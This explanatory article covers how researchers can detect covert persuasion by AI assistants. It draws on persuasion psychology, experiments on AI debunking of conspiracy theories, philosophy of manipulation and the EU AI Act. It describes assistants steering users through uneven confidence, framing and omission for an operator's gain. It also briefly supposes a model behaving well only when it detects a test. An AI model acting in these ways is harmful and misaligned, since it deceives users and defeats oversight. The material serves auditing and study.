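# Detecting covert persuasion by AI assistants: confidence, fluency, framing and tone

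## Arguments, peripheral cues and the basics of measuring persuasion

Covert persuasion by an AI assistant is a change in a user's belief or choice that the assistant causes without the user recognising its influence. The assistant may be a chatbot, a search tool or a writing aid. Its replies can contain arguments, which are reasons or evidence about whether a claim is true or a choice is good. They also carry peripheral cues, which are features of a message or its source, such as confident wording, polish or a friendly tone, that can change belief without adding a reason. Social psychologists were studying both long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary and the basic experimental design used to study covert persuasion come from their work.

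Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to repair a ten-year-old car or replace it. One possible reply is:

> Repair it. The work costs $1,800, the car is worth about $3,000, and your mechanic expects two or three more years from it. This is clearly the better choice.

Another is:

> Repairing it might be the better choice. The work costs $1,800, the car is worth about $3,000, and your mechanic expects two or three more years from it. It's hard to be sure, though.

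Both replies give the same facts and the same recommendation. A reader who works through the numbers should reach much the same conclusion from either, and may notice that neither includes the price of a replacement. A reader who is late for work may take the assured tone as a sign that the matter is settled, and book the repair. The hedged version might lead that same reader to ask a friend, but some people trust an adviser more for admitting doubt. The cue effect is the difference in belief between people who get the same claims with and without a given cue. Only an experiment can show its size or direction.

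### Two routes to a changed mind

Early studies of persuasion had conflicting results. Expert sources raised agreement in some, made no difference in others and lowered it in a few. The leading theory of the 1970s explained persuasion by the thoughts people have about a message. As Petty and Briñol recall in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, it therefore did little to explain how people change their minds while hardly thinking at all. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model to fill that gap. The fullest short statement of the model is Petty and Cacioppo (1986), *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*.

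The theory assumes that people want to hold correct attitudes but cannot examine every message they receive. Elaboration is how much a person thinks about the merits of what a message says, and it runs on a continuum from no thought at all to close examination of every argument. It depends on the person's motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when the issue affects the person directly, when the person is responsible for the decision, or when the person enjoys thinking (a trait called "need for cognition"). Distraction reduces ability, while background knowledge and a comprehensible message increase it.

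When motivation and ability are both high, people take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. They test the arguments against what they already know, and the thoughts this produces make them more or less favourable. Strong arguments persuade them, and weak ones can put them off. If either motivation or ability is missing, any change comes by the peripheral route, in which a cue attaches a good or bad feeling to the proposal or allows a quick inference such as "experts are usually right". Petty and Cacioppo compare two students sitting a multiple-choice test. One has studied and reasons about each question. The other hasn't studied and may be thinking quite hard, but not about the subject of the question, and picks "b" because the last two answers were "c".

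It follows that the less people scrutinise the arguments, the more the cues count, and the reverse. Another prediction is that attitudes people form by weighing arguments last longer, guide behaviour more and resist opposing arguments better than attitudes that rest on a cue. An assistant's tone should therefore matter most on questions a user cares little about or cannot follow, and its effect should fade. But Petty and Cacioppo add that constant reminders of the cue may be enough to win a purchase or a vote, and many people consult an assistant every day. They also allow that an attitude might change without the person's awareness when motivation and ability are very low and a strong feeling becomes linked to the proposal.

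Shelly Chaiken developed a closely related theory, the heuristic-systematic model. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), Chaiken distinguishes systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a rule of thumb learned from experience, such as "experts can be trusted," "people tend to agree with people they like" or "a message that other listeners reject is probably wrong." Rules of thumb save effort but lead to more mistakes, so Chaiken expected people to drop them when being right matters. In her first experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the same topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, whether or not the administrator was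 likable. Those who expected to discuss a different topic were persuaded more by the likable administrator, regardless of the number of arguments.

The two theories disagree about what happens when both kinds of processing occur together. Petty and Cacioppo stress the trade-off between them. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) summarises the later versions of Chaiken's model, in which a cue and an argument can add to each other, the argument can override the cue, or the cue can affect how readers judge the argument, so that the same sentence seems sounder when an expert has written it. If this last effect is common, careful readers are more susceptible to an assistant's manner than the simple trade-off suggests.

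### From one user to an effect size

If a user reads the assured reply and then repairs the car, that doesn't show that the reply persuaded them. They may have already planned to repair it, the $1,800 figure may have convinced them, or the mechanic may have called that afternoon. Researchers can't observe what the same person would have done without the reply, so they compare groups instead.

The comparison works only if the groups are alike to begin with. People who choose a blunt assistant probably differ from people who choose a cautious one in ways that also affect what they do with their cars. Random assignment, in which chance decides who sees which reply, removes this problem. With enough people, the groups then resemble each other in everything else, including traits nobody measured, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the replies. Researchers often add a control group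 that sees no reply, or one on an unrelated topic, to find out what people would have believed anyway.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 percent of 1,000 people in the control group would repair the car, compared with 62 percent of 1,000 who read the hedged reply and 66 percent of 1,000 who read the assured one. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so the hedged reply moved people by 12 points and the assured reply by 16. The cue effect is the difference between the two replies, 4 points. Someone who compared only the assured reply with the control group would attribute all 16 points to tone, four times its actual effect. Even with 1,000 people in each group, the 4-point gap is uncertain, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about six times in a hundred, so measuring cue effects requires large samples.

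Many studies ask for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, and their scales differ. To compare results, researchers divide the shift in ratings by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group. If ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have an SD of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58 percent of it.

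It also matters whether a scale measures beliefs or attitudes. *Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) defines a belief as a judgement of how probable it is that a thing has some attribute or outcome, and an attitude as a summary evaluation of the thing as good or bad. For example, "the repair will last two years" expresses a belief, while "repairing is a good idea" expresses an attitude. The classic theories are about attitudes, but much of what people ask an assistant concerns beliefs, so researchers have to decide which of the two a test measures before they apply a prediction from those theories.

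### The exam experiment of 1981

Chaiken's design had a flaw. Readers can see that six arguments are more than two without reading them, so the number of arguments can itself serve as a cue. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) avoided this flaw in the best-known test of the trade-off, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, by keeping the number of arguments at eight and varying their quality.

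They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor was considering changes of policy and that the psychology department was helping to rate some recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Each student then heard a recording, by the same male speaker every time, which argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things and crossed them, which gave eight groups:

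- Involvement. Half the students read that the changes would come the following year, and so would affect them; the other half read that they would come in ten years.
- Source. The report behind the recording came either from a class at a local high school or from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor.
- Argument quality. The strong version relied on statistics and other data, for instance that exams had reversed a decline in test scores elsewhere. The weak version leaned on opinion and anecdote, such as the author's friend who had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

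Afterwards the students rated the exam on four scales, such as good–bad and foolish–wise, and said how much they agreed with the proposal. The researchers converted the answers to standard scores, where one unit is roughly one standard deviation and higher scores mean more support.

| | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| High involvement, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| High involvement, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
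| Low involvement, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Low involvement, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |
| Control group, no message | −0.18 | |

The study is famous for the pattern that appears when the rows are averaged. Among students whom the exam would affect, better arguments added about 1.1 units and a better source added about 0.1. Among the other students, better arguments added about 0.3 and a better source about 0.7. Every student in a given argument condition heard the same words, so the name on the report was a cue largely separate from the content of the arguments.

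The evidence for this result is weaker than its fame suggests. With about 18 students in each group, the statistical test for the shift in the source's influence only just passed the usual 5 percent threshold, while the test for argument quality passed more comfortably. Among the low-involvement students, the expert source made a statistically clear difference only when the arguments were weak. The researchers recruited the control group of 18 students about two years later, at the request of the journal's reviewers, so comparisons with it are less reliable than comparisons among the eight original groups. Relative to the control group, only the two groups that combined high involvement with strong arguments showed clear persuasion. Part of the source's effect on uninvolved students may therefore have come from the high-school class putting them off rather than the Carnegie Commission persuading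 them. Any test that compares an assured reply with a hedged one and has no control group is ambiguous in the same way, because a difference could mean that assurance persuades people or that hedging puts them off.

In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann replaced the exam with a magazine advertisement and the report's author with either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The endorser again had more influence on people with little stake in the product.

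### Objections to the two routes

Critics have complained since at least 1990 that part of the theory is true by definition. Petty and Cacioppo choose their strong arguments by pretest, counting an argument as strong if people who think about it have mostly favourable thoughts. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe pointed out that it is then hardly a discovery that strong arguments persuade people who think about them. A study that failed to find the effect would only show that its arguments had not been strong.

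The best answer is to grade the arguments by a standard that does not depend on whether they persuade. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) did this for eighteen of the exam arguments, using a checklist of questions from argumentation theory, such as whether an effect could have some other cause. The strong arguments got favourable answers on 90 percent of the checks and unfavourable answers on 3 percent, compared with 71 and 25 percent for the weak arguments. So the strong arguments really are better, but ordinary readers may be responding to something else in them. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz separated how likely a promised benefit is from how desirable it is, and participants saw a difference between the strong and weak arguments only in desirability. A reader may therefore think at length about a message and still miss that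 its evidence does not support its claim.

The circularity matters little when measuring a cue effect, because both versions use the same arguments and researchers don't need to judge how strong they are. It is a bigger problem when predicting who will be susceptible.

A second complaint is that one feature can play several roles. Petty and Cacioppo acknowledge that a variable can serve as an argument, act as a cue, or change how much and in what direction people think. An attractive model in a shampoo advertisement is a cue to a viewer who barely looks and evidence to one who wonders whether the product works. In a 1983 study by Puckett and colleagues, an attractive source made people read more carefully, which raised agreement when the arguments were strong and lowered it when they were weak. Allowing for several roles is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since almost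 any result fits one of them. Researchers can address this by stating in advance which role a feature should play and varying argument quality alongside it. Confident wording is probably working as a cue if it raises agreement with strong and weak arguments alike, whereas it is making people think if it widens the gap between them.

Confident wording is especially hard to classify as an argument or a peripheral cue. When an adviser's certainty matches the evidence, a word like "clearly" is an accurate sign of how strong the case is, and a listener can reasonably give it weight. The wording is purely a peripheral cue when nothing in the evidence supports it.

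Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson went further and denied that there are two routes. On their account, people always draw a conclusion by combining a piece of evidence with a rule they already believe. "Freon destroys the ozone layer" leads to "ban freon" through the rule that whatever destroys the ozone layer should be banned. "Dr Smith is an expert" leads to the same conclusion through the rule that experts are right. The evidence varies in length and difficulty, and older experiments had confused these differences with the difference between arguments and cues. Kruglanski and Thompson looked at thirteen prominent studies, including the exam experiment. The cue came before the arguments in nine and alongside them in the other four. The two judged the cue easier to process in all thirteen, which would explain why distracted and indifferent people relied on it.

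They then ran the exam study with a hard cue. Students at the University of Maryland read a full page of an educator's credentials, either in curriculum research or in physical education for young children, before reading his letter in favour of the exam. This time the source mattered to the students with something at stake, who averaged 0.22 for the expert and −0.95 for the non-expert on a scale from −4 to 4. For students with nothing at stake, the averages for the two sources did not differ reliably.

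Defenders of the two-route theory reply that a page of relevant credentials can count as an argument under the theory's own rules if someone who may have to sit the exam reads it carefully. They add that Petty and Cacioppo had always said the peripheral route could involve complicated reasoning. Kruglanski and Thompson's article drew fifteen commentaries, including one from Petty's group, and Kruglanski and Thompson answered them in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999). A later comparison, *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion?*, favours the older theory and concludes that the single-route account explains nothing the older one cannot accommodate. The defence is fair, but it relies on the same flexibility in the theory that critics object to.

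The dispute has limited importance for someone testing an assistant, because both camps expect a short, easy cue to sway a hurried reader. They disagree about long, technical displays of expertise, which a language model can produce easily. For these displays, the Maryland result is a reason not to assume that attentive users are immune. Most of the cues in older studies also came before the message, as a name or a title. An assistant's tone is part of every sentence of its argument, so the effect sizes from those studies may not apply to assistants.

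### Where a lean comes from, and when a cue has a direction

A lean is the option or position that an assistant's replies favour. Its simplest source is an instruction from the operator, the business that builds a product on a language model. Operators can give the assistant standing instructions that users normally never see, and may use them to make it favour their own brand. A lean can also be an accident of training. Developers commonly have people rate a model's replies and then train it towards the replies that score well. If the raters prefer decisive answers or one side of an issue, training can produce the same lean in the model without anyone intending it. The remaining possibility is that training leaves a model with an aim that no developer or operator chose, and that its replies serve that aim.

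The source of a lean affects how an investigator can find it. An instruction is text that someone with access can read. A habit from training isn't written down, so it shows only as a pattern over many replies. A model with its own aim might behave well whenever it detects a test, which would make the pattern in its replies misleading.

A lean and a cue are different things, and a cue on its own does not push belief towards any particular side. As a rough sketch, write a reader's preference for repairing the car over replacing it as

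preference = (arguments for repair − arguments for replacement) + *k* × (certainty about repair − certainty about replacement)

where *k* stands for how much this reader responds to a confident tone. If the reply sounds equally sure about both options, the second bracket is zero and *k* drops out, however large it is. If the repair "will certainly hold" while a replacement "could perhaps turn out to be reliable", the bracket is positive and the reader drifts towards repair on the strength of the adverbs.

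The same holds across many conversations. An assistant might tell some owners to repair their cars and others to replace them, depending on the car, and sound confident every time. More people will follow its advice, which may be a separate problem, but its tone doesn't push users as a group towards repair. It would if the assistant sounded confident whenever it recommended a repair and hesitant whenever it recommended a replacement. Nobody could detect this pattern from a single reply, and each user sees only the replies they receive.

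An honest assistant should sound surer about the repair if the evidence for it is better, so uneven certainty does not prove anything improper. Auditors need to look for a difference in certainty that the difference in evidence does not explain. They can search for this in the replies alone, before recruiting participants.

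## Deciding which influence counts as covert

An investigator who suspects covert persuasion has to find out whether the assistant's manner changed what someone believes, and whether that person knew. An experiment can measure the manner's effect on belief, but the person's awareness is harder to establish because there are several things they might have known.

### The cue effect as a quantity

Let Y(content, style) stand for what a reader believes after a reply with that content in that style. Each reader has one value of Y for the reply with the cue and another for the same claims without it. The cue effect is the average difference across readers:

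cue effect = average of [Y(same content, cue present) − Y(same content, cue absent)]

Researchers estimate this average by random assignment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that repairing the ten-year-old car is the better choice. The researchers write two sets of claims. The full set mentions that the transmission will probably fail next year, and the selective set leaves this out. Each set comes in hedged and assured wording, which gives four average ratings:

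| | Hedged | Assured | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full content | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| Selective content | 60 | 66 | 6 |

An assistant that sounds sure and leaves out the transmission moves readers from 50 to 66. Those 16 points reflect changes in both content and style, so they are not a cue effect. Leaving the transmission out of the hedged reply adds 10 points, and then making the wording assured adds 6. In the other order, the wording adds 3 points and the omission adds 13. Both calculations are correct, so a study has to state which claims it held fixed, and its result may not apply to other claims.

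Averages can also hide differences between readers. The 3 points in the top row could mean that every reader rose by 3, or that half rose by 10 while the other half, put off by the assured tone, fell by 4. Even when the average cue effect is zero, the cue could be moving almost everyone, with the rises and falls cancelling out.

Nothing in the formula refers to awareness. A reader could notice the assured wording, suspect its purpose and still move by 6 points.

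### Four things a user can fail to notice

Imagine that a chain of garages runs the assistant and has instructed it to favour repairs. Everything it tells owners about their cars is true, but it sounds sure about repair and hesitant about replacement. An owner who follows its advice may be unaware of any of these:

- **The cue:** the wording is surer about one option than the other.
- **The effect:** with even wording, this owner would have been less keen on the repair.
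- **The lean:** the assistant's replies favour repair, for other owners as well.
- **The intent:** the chain wrote the instruction in order to sell repairs.

A car owner can notice the cue, the effect, the lean or the intent and miss the other three. One owner might remark on how sure the assistant sounds but insist that only the figures mattered. She has noticed the cue but not the effect, the lean or the intent. Another sees the garage's logo and guesses both the lean and the intent, but misses the uneven wording. A journalist with a leaked copy of the instruction could know about the cue, the lean and the intent, and still misjudge how the wording affected her own opinion. The effect is the hardest to notice because it is the difference between the opinion a person forms and the one they would have formed with different wording, and each person experiences only the first.

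Persuasion is covert when people don't notice its effect on them. Missing the cue, the lean or the intent makes them more likely to miss the effect, but it isn't the same thing. A questionnaire that only asks whether people "noticed anything" doesn't distinguish between these four things. If the lean is an accident of training, there may also be no intent to notice.

### Cases between cue and argument

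The formula assumes that content and style are separable, and several common features of an assistant's replies make that difficult.

How much weight a reader should give confident wording depends on how much more often the speaker's confident claims turn out to be true than its hesitant ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant writes "this will certainly hold" for 60 percent of the repairs that last and 20 percent of those that fail. The phrase is three times as likely when the repair is good, so a reader who gave the repair a 50 percent chance of lasting should raise that to 75 percent. If the assistant uses the phrase for 60 percent of both kinds, the reader's estimate should not change. Whether a 25-point shift is sound reasoning or a mistake therefore depends on the assistant's record, which a user can't judge from one conversation. An experiment that adds "certainly"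 at random breaks any link between the word and the evidence, so it measures how strongly people respond to the word but not whether they would be wrong to respond to it in ordinary use.

Frames raise a similar problem. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90 percent survive it than when they hear that 10 percent die, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The two statements are logically equivalent, but the frame may not be a pure cue. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that equivalent frames can still leak information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. A surgeon who talks about survival may well think the operation is a good idea, and a patient who infers this has learned something about the surgeon's opinion. If the assistant chooses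 a frame because the garage told it to, an owner who makes the same sensible inference will be misled.

Every reply has to use some frame or tone, but that doesn't excuse using one to influence the user covertly. In the encyclopedia's example, some bumping is unavoidable on a crowded subway car, but a man still does wrong when he deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

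A large number of facts can work as a cue too. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK in which models that packed more facts into their answers were more persuasive. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation. Facts are an obvious example of such reasons, but an owner who receives twenty-five facts about gearboxes and checks none of them may assume that anyone with so many facts must be right. Researchers could test whether people respond to the content of the facts or to their number by substituting the same number of facts with no bearing on the choice. If people respond to the number, most of the persuasion should remain.

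Omission is the reverse case, where an assistant can write in an entirely neutral style, say nothing false, and still steer readers through content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a nutrition label may steer people by its selection of true information. Matched replies make the same claims, so comparing them cannot detect an omission, and an investigator who varies only the style could clear an assistant that steers mostly by what it leaves out. In the invented table, the omission moved readers further than the wording did.

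### Tests for when influence is manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence of this kind wrong, and their tests give different verdicts on the garage's assistant.

A common definition of manipulation, influence that bypasses reason, is too narrow or too broad depending on what "bypasses reason" means. If it means what people imagine subliminal advertising or hypnosis can do, hardly anything qualifies. Guilt trips don't, and neither does the garage's assistant, since the car's owner read the figures and thought about them. If it means any non-rational influence, even dressing up for a job interview qualifies. Some philosophers have therefore looked for a definition in between. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. This fits the garage well, because its assistant would sound more confident about repair whatever state the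 car was in.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind and several universities define manipulation specifically for AI. They count an output as manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do; works by exploiting biases and rules of thumb or by misrepresenting information; and is likely to degrade people's decision-making. Rational persuasion relies instead on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The researchers also separate outcome harms, such as a wasted $1,800, from process harms to a person's autonomy, and argue that manipulation involves a process harm even when the outcome is good.

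This definition suits auditors because they don't have to show that the influence was hidden or that anyone intended it. The garage's assistant meets it if owners rely on the rule that people who sound sure usually know, and make worse decisions as a result. But that rule works well when the speaker is well calibrated, so the auditor still has to check the assistant's confidence against the evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice, as with a fitness coach who both cites proven health benefits and shames clients about their bodies.

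Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that the problem is hidden influence, so awareness matters rather than rationality. They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are tempting them, and the person knows it. But if other friends secretly plan to post true articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, they are manipulating the person, even though the result is a better decision. By this standard, the garage manipulates owners even when repair is the right choice. If it disclosed in a clear notice above the chat that it runs the assistant and that the assistant favours repairs, the charge of manipulation would be much weaker, although the cue effect might still be 6 points.

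One objection is that nagging and guilt trips are perfectly visible, yet most people call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that anyone who knowingly gives in to a guilt trip has either been unable to resist, which is coercion, or acted on a bad reason. Their reply is consistent, but it departs from how people use the word "manipulative". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think not, because people can guess roughly why the warnings are there. But people would be right to feel manipulated if the alcohol industry had secretly funded the warnings in order to turn smokers into drinkers. For an assistant, this implies that users need to be able to work out which way it leans and the intent behind that, but don't need to understand how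 an adverb affects them.

Susser and colleagues add two requirements. Someone must intend the influence to be hidden, which excludes a bias that training produced by accident. The influence must also succeed, so the replies alone can't prove manipulation. They use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to succeed.

Requiring intent is hard to apply to machines. The philosopher Michael Klenk loosens this requirement by treating manipulation as negligent influence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether their method shows people real reasons. A developer who rewards decisive answers without checking whether the evidence supports them could be manipulative in this sense without meaning to steer anyone.

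A third test is whether users would accept the influence if they knew about it. Susser and colleagues quote Allen Wood's version, in which manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they saw the matter clearly. Researchers can approximate this test by showing owners the garage's instruction and both wordings, then asking whether they are happy with how they decided. Sarah Buss objects that people would not always reject manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it and many people are glad of the result. A defender can answer that manipulation people would accept isn't the wrongful kind. The practical difficulties seem worse, since an owner whose car still runs may not mind, while one whose transmission failed may be furious, even though the assistant treated them identically. Owners who deny that the wording had any effect will also see nothing to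 object to.

An investigator doesn't have to settle all this. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the specific feature that prompts the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. The garage case has two such features: certainty that doesn't match the evidence, and a lean that owners don't know about. An investigator can look for each separately.

### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems. It covers putting such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, if all of the following hold:

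- The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

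The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the article. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that all of the article's conditions must be met for the prohibition to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority on the article's interpretation.

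The third condition has the same form as the cue effect, but it concerns a decision instead of a belief. An experiment that finds a shift in ratings therefore doesn't establish a breach. The garage case probably also fails the significant-harm requirement, unless an unnecessary $1,800 repair would ruin the owner. An assistant that used the same uneven wording to talk patients out of cancer treatment would be a much stronger case.

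Of the four kinds of unawareness, unawareness of the cue matters most in the law. Subliminal techniques are defined as ones that people don't consciously perceive, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the article as aimed at AI that subtly manipulates people without their noticing. Users can see confident wording, so it could only count as a manipulative or deceptive technique. According to a recital in the Act's preamble, those also include techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so unawareness isn't strictly necessary. Users don't have to be unaware of the lean or the intent either, though hiding a sponsor might help to show that a technique was deceptive. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, which is hard to reconcile with the word "purposefully" but follows from the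 phrase "or the effect".

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines for breaches of Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026. Chatbots have also had to tell users that they are talking to an AI since that day, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The car owner would not learn from that notice about the uneven wording, its effect, the lean towards repair or the garage's reasons for it.

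## How much an AI persuades when its arguments are removed

Before running a test, an investigator needs to estimate the likely effect size to decide how many people to recruit. One way is to remove the arguments from an AI's messages and measure how much the messages still persuade. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closest to doing this, in two experiments with 2,193 American adults who each believed a conspiracy theory.

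### Taking a dialogue apart

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and wrote out what had led them to it. An AI condensed this into one sentence, such as "The US government faked the moon landing", and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then chatted for three rounds with a language model instructed to talk them out of it, and rated the same sentence again.

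The same researchers had shown in 2024 that chats like this substantially lower belief, and they now wanted to know why. An AI might persuade because it has the relevant facts, because people think machines are neutral, or because a patient, friendly chat makes them less defensive. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people and OpenAI's GPT-4, the researchers changed one feature at a time.

| Version | What changed | People | Fall in belief (points) |
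|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the AI argued with reasons and evidence | 333 | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI kept its replies short, at about half the words | 137 | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Participants were told it was a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
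| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence left out the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated the belief before giving their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only No Facts differed reliably from the baseline. Its instructions ruled out counterevidence, alternative explanations and critical thinking, but the AI still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. Of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5 percent ended below it in the baseline version, compared with 5.7 percent in No Facts.

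The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 14.6 points after a full chat and by 11.8 after a single message written for each person. It fell by 1.4 points in a third group, who chatted about something unrelated (the American medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs). A small drop like this is expected even without persuasion, because the researchers kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher, and people selected for high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the second time.

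The first experiment had no such group, so its figures include this drift. Subtracting 1.4 points from each gives:

- baseline: 10.9 − 1.4 = 9.5 points
- No Facts: 3.8 − 1.4 = 2.4 points
- share remaining: 2.4 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 25 percent

On this estimate, about a quarter of the persuasion survived the removal of the arguments.

### Why a quarter is only a rough figure

The 1.4 points come from a different experiment, with a different model and different participants, and random assignment makes groups comparable only within an experiment. The estimate is also imprecise. Costello and colleagues put the gap between No Facts and the baseline at 7.2 points, with a 95 percent interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 2.8 to 11.4. Compared with 9.5 points, that range means the remaining share could be anything from zero to about 70 percent. The share also depends on which theories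 are included. Among people whose theory was false or mostly false, the falls were 13.4 points at baseline and 2.9 in No Facts, and the same subtraction leaves about an eighth.

A bigger problem is that the model in No Facts replaced the baseline chat's arguments with stories, metaphors and appeals to feeling. It told one believer in a UFO cover-up about children hearing tales of hidden treasure, and that person's belief dropped from 85 to 10. The researchers had another model rate the first message of each chat for 16 persuasion strategies. No Facts scored 1.8 SD higher than the baseline on stories and metaphors, 0.6 SD higher on appeals to empathy and harm, and the same on building rapport. Some of the 2.4 points may therefore come from storytelling that an ordinary reply wouldn't contain.

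The instructions also didn't remove every argument. The AI asked someone who believed in an ancient ruling group to think how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, and then to imagine a worldwide group keeping one for centuries. That is a good argument, and this person's belief fell from 75 to 50. Even just saying that a theory is false gives listeners some reason to doubt it if they think the AI is usually right.

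The No Facts instructions also removed some peripheral cues. The share of first messages that cited credible sources fell from 80 percent in the baseline version to 2 percent in No Facts, and the share that appealed to agreement among experts fell from 63 to 3 percent. These cues resemble the one in the 1981 exam experiment, which was the name of an expert body. So the 7.1 points that No Facts lost can't all be attributed to the loss of arguments.

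No Facts measures how much an AI can persuade with hardly any claims. Even a perfect version of it would not have measured the cue effect, which is the difference a cue makes when the claims stay the same. The two would match if the effects of arguments and cues simply added up. But a confident tone may persuade mainly by making an argument seem stronger, in which case No Facts would understate the cue effect because it contains little argument to strengthen. Or a cue may matter only when people have no better basis for judging, and then No Facts would overstate its effect.

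### Changing the cues and keeping the arguments

Some of the other versions come closer to measuring cues. In Overt and Adversarial, the AI had the same instructions as at baseline, and only the description that participants read beforehand changed. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds lowered its effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 6.1 to a gain of 2.5, so most of the persuasion did not depend on hiding the intent. Calling the chat a debate made even less difference.

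The Just-the-Facts and Concise versions of the AI were much less friendly than the baseline, scoring 1.4 and 1.1 SD lower on rapport, but still argued from evidence. Just-the-Facts relied on evidence about as much as the baseline did, while Concise made about a third fewer factual claims. Neither version persuaded less than the baseline, and their estimated persuasive effects were slightly higher. This is the study's best evidence that warmth adds little to a strong factual case.

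But the experiment could miss quite large effects. Each of these comparisons had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 6 or 7 points, more than half the baseline effect, so the study would probably have missed a 3-point effect of friendliness. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that none of these features is necessary for a large effect. They include the AI's skill with words among the features their data count against, but no version tested that skill directly, since none kept the claims fixed while varying how confidently or smoothly the AI expressed them.

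One result suggests that a cue could matter more than the quarter implies. Before the chat, participants rated how much they trusted AI tools such as ChatGPT. Across the second experiment and the two from 2024, with 2,594 people, the chat lowered belief by 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below average in trust and by 17.4 points among those one standard deviation above. That 6.7-point gap is nearly three times the 2.4 points that remained in No Facts. Trust was not randomly assigned, so people who trust AI may be easier to persuade by this method for other reasons. Relying on a source you trust is also sensible when you can't check its facts yourself. Still, the same facts may be more persuasive from a source that seems trustworthy, and an assistant's manner could affect how trustworthy it seems.

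### More claims, more persuasion

A much larger study of political persuasion also suggests that facts help persuade people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Each model had instructions to persuade the person, often with a particular strategy such as storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values, or giving facts and evidence.

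The instruction to give facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values and "deep canvassing", a doorstep campaigning technique that relies on sympathetic listening, both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions in the study, and for 75 percent among models that had been through their developers' own training.

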